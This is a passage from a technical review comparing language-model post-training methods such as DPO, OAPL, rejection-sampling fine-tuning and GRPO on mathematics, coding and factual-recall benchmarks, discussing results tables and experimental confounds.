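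| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 32.0% |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 67.5% | 26.7% | 48.2% |
| Online RL (SimpleRL-Zero) | 77.2% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.8% |
| Online RL (PURE-VR) | 79.8% | 36.8% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 47.7% |

The averages are almost equal, but they count AMC (40 problems) and AIME (30 problems) as much as the three much larger tests. On those three, DPO averages 49.0%, roughly matching one online model, SimpleRL-Zero (49.4%), but falling behind the other, PURE-VR (52.8%).

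It did use less compute. The six rounds took about a day on four A800 GPUs, compared with a day on eight A100s for PURE-VR and a day and a half on 32 H100s for SimpleRL-Zero. In each round, sampling took 2 to 2.5 hours and training took one hour. Training again on the old pool would therefore take about 30% as long as a new round.

Tu and colleagues ran three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, by which point accuracy had almost stopped improving. They then raised the temperature to 1.0 for two rounds and 1.2 for the last round to get more varied solutions, and report further gains.

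Their single-round experiments suggest why the gains run out. One round on answer-checked pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.2% to 74.2%, but its pass@8 barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it didn't solve more problems within eight attempts. The gain also depended on the starting model. On four tests, the same procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to fall short in long training runs because it lacks exploration.

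### Regression on an estimated advantage

DPO becomes less suitable as its pairs age, because its loss never sets a point at which a failure is unlikely enough. Ritter and colleagues designed a method for old data, Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL), that does set one. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as DPO, but measures movement from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy of the model that wrote the current pool. The best policy then satisfies

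$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is an advantage, the solution's score minus a value for the problem. That value is the $\beta\log Z(x)$ that DPO eliminates by subtracting one solution's reward from another's. OAPL needs no pairs because it estimates the value from a group of $G$ solutions to the problem:

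$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)\right)$$

With ten samples from the running example, three of them correct, the estimate is 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 0.1. It approaches the average score, 0.30, as β grows very large and the best score in the group, 1, as β nears zero.

Training then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation:

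$$L_{\text{OAPL}} = \sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1, a correct solution with an advantage of 0.12 has a target probability about 3.3 times its original value. An incorrect solution has an advantage of −0.88, which makes its target about 6,600 times lower than its original probability. The penalty on an incorrect solution shrinks to zero as its probability approaches the target, and if the probability falls too far, the loss pushes it back up. IPO similarly sets a target for the gap between two solutions, whereas OAPL sets one for each solution separately.

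If every solution in a group fails, every advantage is zero. Such a group would have no effect on GRPO's update, but OAPL's loss still keeps the solutions' probabilities near their original values. This could slow learning on problems the model hasn't solved yet. In their programming experiment, Ritter and colleagues dropped the problems with no correct solution in the first pool.

After a set number of updates, the trainer copies its weights to the sampling model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and discards the pool. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with each copy, the policy can move far from the original model over several pools. OAPL doesn't weight samples by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it avoids the extreme values that make importance sampling unstable on long solutions.

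For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with OAPL and replaced the sampling model every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used solutions at most one update old and corrected for the mismatch with importance weights. OAPL had higher pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 than GRPO on three sets of competition problems, based on the average of the best accuracy from each of three runs. GRPO's entropy collapsed during training and OAPL's did not, which probably helped OAPL on pass@5 and pass@10. OAPL training also remained stable with 100 updates between replacements.

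The programming experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained the model on them for one epoch, about 400 updates. They then sampled a second pool for 4,000 of the problems and trained on it for four epochs. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which another group had trained from the same starting model with a GRPO variant.

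OAPL used about 200,000 sampled solutions and DeepCoder about 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's training had a shorter length limit, and counting each of those solutions as half lowers its total to about 580,000, still nearly three times OAPL's. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints from the second pool. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. Even so, OAPL came close to the result of a long online run using two stored pools.

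### Why training on old samples can work

OAPL's equations don't fully explain its success. In May 2026, Sakhi and colleagues showed that this kind of regression generally doesn't end at the KL target. The loss gives every solution its own target, but the probabilities must still add up to one, and the two requirements can conflict. If $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of a solution's final probability to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $A$ is its advantage, the end point satisfies

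$$\log\rho(y) + \tau\,\rho(y) = \frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Here τ is one number per problem, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Its sign depends on the average of $\exp(A/\beta)$ over the old model's solutions. If that average is exactly 1, τ is zero and ρ equals $\exp(A/\beta)$, the KL target. If it is above 1, τ is positive and ρ grows more slowly than an exponential:

| A/β | ρ when τ = 0 (the KL target) | ρ when τ = 1 |
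|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

A policy with positive τ still favours high-scoring solutions, but doesn't put nearly all its probability on the few that happened to be in the pool. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, meaning the same kind of caution that a lowered baseline introduces. If the average is below 1, τ is negative and ρ grows faster than an exponential, so small errors in the advantage can change the policy drastically.

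OAPL's value estimate puts it on the wrong side of this threshold. Within any one group, $\exp(\hat A/\beta)$, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, averages exactly 1. But a solution's estimated advantage depends on how many other solutions in its group are correct, and the policy can fit only the average of that estimate across groups. The exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials, so the overall average falls below 1 when computed from the fitted advantages.

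In practice, Ritter and colleagues used one β for the value estimate and another for the loss. According to Sakhi and colleagues, the β in the value estimate was much larger, which moves the estimate towards the group's average score. In the running example, with β = 0.1 in the loss, the estimate would fall from 0.88 towards 0.30, and the advantage of a correct solution would rise from 0.12 towards 0.70. The average of $\exp(A/\beta)$ would then be well above 1, so τ would be positive.

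Sakhi and colleagues get the same effect with a single β by setting the advantage directly:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \bar r + \beta$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score. They prove that τ is then at least 1. In the running example at β = 1, training would end with a pass rate of 0.41, compared with 0.54 at the KL target. At β = 0.1, it would end at 0.93 instead of 0.9999, with C still at 0.06. The baseline is the group average minus a fixed amount, as in AsymRE, but the squared penalty also stops the log-probabilities of failures from falling without limit.

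They tested this advantage on Qwen3-8B, using samples up to 32, 128 and 256 updates old. Their version kept improving at every setting. OAPL lost entropy and accuracy when β was small, and became unstable as the samples got older. The OAPL runs used a single β for both purposes, instead of the separate values that Sakhi and colleagues credit for OAPL's stability. The experiment therefore supports their account of why the plain formula is fragile, but doesn't show that their version beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

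### Where published recipes place each stage

Most developers use several of these methods in sequence, typically starting with imitation, because the later stages need problems that the model sometimes solves. If the pass rate on a problem is 0.02, eight samples have a 15% chance of containing both correct and incorrect solutions. If imitation first raises the pass rate to 0.20, the chance becomes 83%, so pair training and GRPO can use the problem far more often.

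*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures what filtering adds before DPO. The study applied DPO to two models with and without a round of filtering first:

| Model | Before either stage | DPO only | Filtering, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

For the smaller model, skipping the filtering stage lost about half of the total gain. The model that skipped it still produced 26,661 preference pairs, only 7% fewer than the filtered one, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the loss. But the model that went through both stages also received more training, which may explain some of its lead. The larger model gained less than a point from the two stages together, so filtering may matter much less for stronger models.

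A strong model also fills a pool of successful attempts faster. In the filtering stage of *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on agents that answer questions about weather data, a 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit in 31.7% of its attempts and a 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%. The developers kept at most two successes per question, preferring those with fewer errors when running code, fewer turns and shorter responses. They trained some models with filtering alone, some with reinforcement learning alone, and some with filtering and then reinforcement learning.

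Olmo 3 Think is a fully open example of the order imitation, preference training, online learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amount of data at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter version:

1. Fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning solutions from two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
2. DPO on about 200,000 pairs.
3. A variant of GRPO, without a KL penalty, on about 105,000 prompts.

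*Olmo 3* reports gains at every stage. According to the paper, DPO took the model beyond what fine-tuning alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. But the DPO pairs contrast a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, so this supports preference training in general, not specifically learning from failures that a verifier has marked. Together, the three stages took about 9 of the 56 days the developers spent on the 32-billion-parameter version.

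The preference stage can also use fresh samples. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, starts from a fine-tuned model and compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two.

DeepSeek-R1's filtering round came between stages of reinforcement learning, so it used solutions from a model that had already improved through online training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the fine-tuning data for the stage before the main run. In both recipes, the fine-tuning data includes solutions that the model could rarely have written before reinforcement learning.

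*Limite 1B* switched between methods more often. Training began with distillation from a stronger model and DPO, followed by two runs of reinforcement learning, two short stages of fine-tuning and a third run of reinforcement learning. During the second reinforcement learning run, the developers doubled the learning rate after 73 updates because the reward was rising too slowly, but the run brought limited improvement and eventually became unstable. *Limite 1B* says that fine-tuning was more efficient at that point than more reinforcement learning on the same model. After each fine-tuning stage, the developers also averaged the weights of several checkpoints before they resumed sampling.

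## Comparing the methods on equal terms

A recipe that alternates between imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning can produce a strong model, but the result doesn't show how much each stage contributed. To find out, researchers have to train the same starting model in several ways and hold everything else constant. This is difficult because filtering, DPO and GRPO differ in more than how they use failed outputs.

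### What a fair comparison has to match

The methods should start from the same model, use the same problems and verifier, and sample the same number of solutions, including those they discard.

The amount of training is harder to match. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on training models to judge code, ran filtering, DPO and GRPO for 781 steps each with a batch size of 64. But a training example in DPO is normally a pair, so with equal steps DPO trains on twice as many solutions as filtering. Matching the tokens instead would halve its steps. Neither choice is neutral, so researchers need to report samples, tokens and steps, whichever they hold constant. More training can also hurt performance. In preliminary filtering runs for *Aletheia*, training on every correct solution caused overfitting, so the final runs used at most five per problem.

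The two methods also need similar tuning effort, because the best of nine settings will usually beat a single untuned one even if the methods are equally good. The problems used for tuning have to be separate from the final test, or the winning setting may have scored best only by luck.

Random variation can be larger than the difference between two methods. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 percentage points when only the random seed for evaluation changed, partly because the 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over 3 points. Averaging many attempts per question reduces this noise, but measuring the variation from training requires repeated training runs.

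An output limit works against any method that makes solutions longer. Researchers should therefore report how many outputs reached the limit, along with pass@1 and pass@k. To measure what failed outputs add, they should compare two runs that differ only in whether they use those outputs, but few experiments do this.

### Filtering against GRPO on a counting task

In an October 2026 comparison, Chaudhry controlled many of these factors, using Qwen3-4B-Base and computer-generated counting problems. In one problem, the model must start with the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, multiply them by 3, take each remainder after division by 7 and subtract 9. The answer is the most common result, −9. Every problem has one integer answer, so checking is simple.

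The experiment tested whether GRPO succeeds because of which problems it learns from. GRPO skips problems whose sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, so it concentrates on those the model sometimes solves. If this selection explains GRPO's success, filtering should do nearly as well on the same problems. Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before training began.

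Each method was run with three seeds on each of three training sets: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model sometimes solved. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 19,200 solutions. Filtering drew 192 per problem from the base model at the start, while GRPO drew 64 from the current model in each of 300 steps. On the curated set, filtering used 14,016 solutions and GRPO still used 19,200. Filtering's learning rate and number of epochs were tuned in a 27-run search, with nine runs for each set, while GRPO used a single recipe adapted from an earlier study.

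These are the results on 300 new problems. Pass@64 comes from the first 100 of them.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Average of eight samples | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Filtering, easy set | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Filtering, mixed set | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Filtering, curated set | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Filtering, curated set, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
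| GRPO, easy set | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed set | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated set | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO's greedy accuracy was 8.4 points higher than filtering's on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set (95% interval 6.7 to 15.1). Only the curated comparison was in the original plan. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results.

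Most of GRPO's improvement over the base model came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest, the base model scored 29.0%, the single-round filtered models 23.3% to 29.7% and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. On the 100 easiest, every trained model in these six combinations scored between 92% and 97%.

The results did not support the selection explanation. Chaudhry had predicted that the curated set would give filtering most of GRPO's advantage, but it slightly lowered filtering's accuracy. The curated set made no clear difference to GRPO, probably because GRPO already selects problems as it trains. On the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight solutions had the same score rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

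### Controls and truncation checks

Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored correctness. With random rewards, greedy accuracy fell to 47.7%. Rewarding the model for stating a final answer within the length limit gave 63.7%, compared with 78.7% for the correctness reward with the same seed. GRPO's greedy improvement therefore depended on the verifier, although each control had only one run.

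The format reward also raised the average accuracy of random samples from 42.5% to 60.3%, a larger gain than filtering produced. Some of the improvement in the table's middle column may therefore come from stating answers more clearly. This matters because GRPO leads single-round filtering by 17 to 25 points in that column, much more than it does under greedy decoding.

GRPO's outputs were longer and more often reached the 4,352-token limit. On the mixed set, the limit cut off 8.7% of test answers from GRPO and 2.0% of those from filtering. Chaudhry recalculated the greedy results, counting every cut-off answer from filtering as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, and GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

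On a separate set of longer problems, the token limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, too many to draw a conclusion. In an exploratory test with a limit of 8,704 tokens, the curated GRPO model led the filtered one by 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the longer problems. The original limit may therefore have made GRPO's lead look smaller than it was.

### How much fresh sampling explains

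Three rounds of filtering tested whether fresh samples could close the gap. Each round drew 64 solutions for each of the 73 curated problems. The first round sampled from the base model, and the next two sampled from the latest trained model. The three rounds used the same total of 14,016 samples and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. They recovered almost the same share of the gap in sampled accuracy, 7.3 of 25.1 points.

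Even the 3.2 points can't all be credited to fresh samples. Three rounds used more training steps than one round (1,963 vs. 1,664) and more accepted solutions (7,828 vs. 6,653). Re-evaluating the same model on another machine could also change test accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

GRPO led the three-round version by another 7.7 points. That gap includes the effect of training on failed solutions, but GRPO also drew new samples 300 times instead of three, weighted solutions relative to others in their group, used a higher learning rate and drew about 5,000 more solutions. Chaudhry did not test these differences separately, so the gap does not show how much training on failed solutions helped.

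The filtering recipe could probably be improved too, since it had no cap on solutions per problem and barely raised greedy accuracy over the base model. All the evidence comes from one artificial task and one model, trained only with LoRA. The three filtering runs on each problem set also shared one pool, so the differences between them understate how much results would vary with new samples.

More compute does not fully explain GRPO's advantage. On the mixed set, filtering took 31.0 GPU-hours and GRPO took 32.0, including tuning and evaluation but excluding the sampling of filtering's shared pool. Once developers know good settings, filtering needs much less compute. Its selected training runs took 7.0 GPU-hours, compared with 27.1 for GRPO's.

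### Filtering with new samples at every iteration

A cleaner way to test whether training on failures matters is to keep sampling online but leave the failures out of the loss. In theory, this should make little difference, because with fresh samples, penalising failures through a baseline doesn't change the average update.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with RAFT, a form of repeated filtering. In each iteration, the current model generates four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. A second version, RAFT++, adds GRPO's clipping rule and its correction for slightly outdated samples. The problems came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000.

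Xiong and colleagues tuned every method and measured average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench:

| Training | Uses failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain REINFORCE, rewards of ±1 | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
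| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, and no measure of variation between training runs was reported. Correcting for stale samples and clipping the updates improved filtering by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama, more than GRPO gained over RAFT++. Plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models even though it also trained on incorrect outputs.

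To find out why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of problems from REINFORCE's training on Llama. Removing problems whose sampled solutions were all wrong raised the training reward substantially. Removing those whose solutions were all correct, or dividing rewards by their standard deviation as GRPO does, helped little. They conclude that most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE comes from ignoring problems with no correct sampled solution, which filtering also does.

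That conclusion fits the squeezing effect, since penalising the solutions to a problem when all of them are wrong may just favour another wrong one. But the paper also reports that subtracting each problem's average reward in REINFORCE did not improve the reward, even though this too gives every solution to an all-wrong problem a weight of zero. This result is harder to explain, and something besides the presence of all-wrong problems must have mattered.

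Failures did seem to help later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as the entropy of its outputs collapsed, and GRPO overtook it. A low-entropy model produces less varied attempts, so filtering yields fewer new solutions to train on. But raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept RAFT++'s entropy more stable and improved its later results on Llama, so at least part of the benefit of failures was available without training on them.

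### When GRPO becomes weighted fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO with a simple verifier is little more than supervised fine-tuning on fresh, filtered samples. With scores of 0 and 1, all correct solutions in a group get the same advantage, and so do all incorrect ones. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the two values are

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

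At $p=0.3$ these are +1.53 and −0.65, as in the running example. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO therefore raises the log-probability of correct solutions with one weight and lowers that of incorrect ones with another.

The version of "filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning" that Samineni and colleagues found comparable to GRPO also penalises failures, so the name can mislead. It uses equal weights instead of GRPO's. They compared it with versions that train on only correct or only incorrect solutions. In all of these versions, the solutions are sampled from the current model. Countdown is a number puzzle like the one in Khalifa and colleagues' cheating experiment.

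| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 0.05% | 22.67% | 0.09% |
| Correct solutions only | 51.71% | 44.01% | 74.98% | 53.57% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 55.27% | 0% | 76.04% | 0% |
| Both, equal weights | 55.72% | 37.86% | 76.37% | 65.89% |
| GRPO | 55.87% | 37.73% | 78.24% | 71.43% |

The comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the methods performed similarly. On Countdown, training on correct solutions alone beat GRPO by 6.3 points with the smaller model but trailed it by 17.9 points with the larger one. Adding the failures with equal weights reduced the 17.9-point gap by about two thirds. Training on failures alone made no progress on Countdown, where the starting model almost never found a correct answer.

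Formatting may explain why the GSM8K scores are so close. In the same study, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to solve mathematics problems, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and over 80% afterwards. It must already have been able to do grade-school arithmetic, so the low starting score almost certainly reflects how it presented its answers. If all the methods fix the format, their scores will be similar even if they differ in what else they teach the model.

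The study also links training on failures to longer outputs. GRPO spreads a solution's penalty over its tokens, so each token in a long wrong solution gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer when training included failures but not when it used only correct solutions. Outputs also grew in Chaudhry's GRPO runs, even though the loss there was not averaged within each solution. Methods that learn from failures may therefore be hurt more by an output limit.

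### Why the results differ

Filtering nearly matched GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments but fell far behind it in Chaudhry's. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the number of problems. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000, enough to run roughly 840 iterations without repeating a problem. In Chaudhry's single-round filtering, the model made four or eight passes over solutions to at most 100 problems, so it had more opportunity to memorise them.

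Fresh samples also reduce filtering's bias towards easy problems as the model improves. If training raises a hard problem's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.50 while an easy problem's stays at 0.95, the easy problem has about twice as many correct solutions as the hard one in a new batch, but still 19 times as many in a fixed pool sampled before training. This could explain much of GRPO's lead on the hardest counting problems, even if training on incorrect solutions contributed nothing.

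The starting points also differed. Every method Xiong and colleagues tested more than doubled Qwen's average accuracy, so much of the gain seems to have been easy to learn. On the counting task, greedy accuracy was already 67.3%, and most of the remaining errors were on hard problems.

Fresh samples can't explain the whole difference, however. Samineni and colleagues also sampled from the current model, and their filtering still lost to GRPO by 17.9 points on one task. Rerunning Chaudhry's experiment with filtering that draws new samples at every step would show how much of the gap remains. Chaudhry did not run this version and points out that the results don't contradict the two earlier studies.

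### Learning from successes alone and failures alone

Another online experiment took the separation further. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct solutions and another only on its incorrect ones. In each iteration, the current model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems from the MATH training set, and the run updated the model with one kind and ignored the other. They measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts:

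| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 22.2% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 50.0% |

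With one attempt per problem, the three trained models scored similarly on both tests. With many attempts, training on successes alone made the model worse than it was before training, while training on failures alone matched or improved on its original performance. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are rough, since the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems out of 30 (16 versus 14). The much larger MATH test shows the same pattern.

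In the running example, averaged over fresh samples, training on failures alone changes the four solutions' scores by exactly the same amounts as training on successes alone. The difference must therefore come from the individual samples and from departures from the simple theory, such as taking several updates per batch.

A training step on a sampled A widens the score gap between the two accepted solutions, A and B, by 0.9, because it raises A's score and lowers B's. A step that penalises C widens that gap by only 0.1. Training on successes therefore depends heavily on which correct solutions happen to be sampled, and a solution whose score rises above the others will appear more often in later samples. Over many steps, this can eliminate correct alternatives. This account fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements, in which entropy dropped quickly when they trained on successes and stayed close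 to the starting model's when they trained on failures.

Training on failures alone can only redistribute probability among solutions that are already plausible under the model, which is why it failed on Countdown. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Giving correct solutions a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones avoided this decline, and the model reached 76.6% pass@1 and 96.7% pass@256 on MATH. At a pass rate of 0.63, that weighting gives correct solutions about 15% of the total weight, which is within the range where TOPR worked best.

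The results also depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-4B's long reasoning mode off, training on failures raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model already reached with that mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, while training on successes brought no improvement. The original experiments used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. Zhu and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the NeurIPS version.

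This comparison doesn't hold everything equal either. The two runs drew the same number of solutions but trained on different numbers of them, and the failures-only run had fewer to train on as the model improved. GRPO also had a KL penalty, which the other two runs lacked.

The result also does not carry over to a fixed pool. There, training on failures alone is the same as AsymRE with a baseline of 1, which is far above the range that AsymRE's guarantee covers.

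### Does training widen what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after online reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

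One objection is that a model with many attempts may guess the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the original model's success on these problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

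Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that reinforcing successes causes much of this narrowing. GRPO both reinforces successes and penalises failures, and its pass@256 on MATH fell between those of the runs that did only one of these. Chaudhry's pass@64 results also show greater reliability without wider coverage, although with only 100 problems the differences are within the margin of error. The few offline results are consistent with this. After DPO, the 27-billion-parameter model in *Sequent-Prover* solved every problem it had solved after supervised fine-tuning and only seven more.

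The one exception Yue and colleagues found was training on a stronger model's solutions, which widened the range of problems a student model could solve because it introduced reasoning the student didn't already produce. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning applies to the methods and released models they tested in 2025, and they suggest that longer training or better exploration might change it.

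### Filtering against DPO

The comparisons so far set filtering against online reinforcement learning. Direct tests against DPO are fewer, and they disagree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with repeated DPO and with RAFT on problems from MATH and Numina-Math. Both methods sampled several solutions from the latest model in each iteration. DPO paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and RAFT trained only on the positive ones. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* gives the results:

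| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 16.4% | 30.2% |
| RAFT | 20.0% | 55.0% | 77.6% | 30.5% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| DPO | 26.7% | 62.5% | 76.8% | 30.9% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| PPO | 43.3% | 62.5% | 79.4% | 33.1% | 40.7% | 51.8% |

DPO's average is 2.6 points higher than RAFT's, but the whole lead comes from two more correct answers on AIME and three more on AMC. On the three larger tests, RAFT averages 48.9% and DPO 48.5%, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either.

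Xiong and colleagues later used the same DPO code and got almost the same DPO average on those three tests, 48.8%, but their RAFT reached 52.3%. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on how well someone implements filtering, though the studies also evaluated the models differently. For example, the original model scored 52.4% on MATH-500 in one study and 41.3% in the other.

A study of factual recall gives filtering a clearer lead. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first. A larger model judged the answers, and the test questions asked about different facts from the training questions. Averaging the three models' scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA gives these results:

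| Training | Samples during training | Uses failures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | none | no | 36.4% |
| Repeated filtering | fresh | no | 38.0% |
| DPO | fixed | yes | 34.7% |
| GRPO | fresh | yes | 43.8% |

Filtering beat DPO in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On a fourth dataset, SimpleQA, the starting models answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly, and no method made much difference.

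But the two methods trained on very different data. Filtering sampled five new answers per question in each of up to 15 rounds and trained on one correct answer per question where it found any. DPO used fixed pairs, with the reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's most common mistake in 16 samples as the rejected one. The model may never have produced the reference answer. The methods therefore differed in where the correct answers came from and whether the data was refreshed during training, as well as in whether they used incorrect answers.

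Ordinary fine-tuning is a closer comparison for DPO here because both learned from the same reference answers. It scored higher than DPO in six of the nine combinations, so adding the model's common mistakes gave no general benefit. That fits the earlier evidence that DPO without a likelihood term can do worse than imitation.

GRPO beat repeated filtering by an average of 5.8 points. This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of training on failed answers, because both methods used five fresh samples per question. However, GRPO kept sampling for eight epochs with its own learning settings, whereas filtering retrained on one answer per question per round and, on Llama, became unstable after an early peak.

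Yang and colleagues also found an advantage of online training that has little to do with penalising failures. They selected the training questions, about 18% of the full set, for which none of 128 samples from the original model was correct. Training with GRPO on these questions alone produced 83% of the gain from training on the full set, because the model occasionally produced correct answers during training and these were reinforced. Filtering a fixed pool of the 128 samples per question would have discarded all of these questions.

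The earlier offline experiments with Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, REDI and Setlur and colleagues' per-step DPO were more favourable to failures.

### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Data | What the researchers matched | Result | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry: filtering and GRPO | 73 or 100 counting problems | Problems, verifier and output limit; samples on two of three sets | GRPO ahead by 8.4 to 10.9 points | Failures, fresh samples and weighting all differ |
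| Chaudhry: one and three rounds of filtering | 73 counting problems | Problems, total samples and settings | Three rounds ahead by 3.2 points | More steps and more accepted solutions |
| Xiong and colleagues: RAFT++ and GRPO | About 860,000 mathematics problems | Problems, fresh samples and clipping; tuning for both | GRPO ahead by 0.2 and 0.8 points | Weighting of solutions; variation between runs unknown |
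| Samineni and colleagues: successes only and GRPO | GSM8K and Countdown | Problems and fresh sampling | From 6.3 points ahead to 17.9 behind on Countdown with Qwen2.5 | Weighting, KL penalty and answer format |
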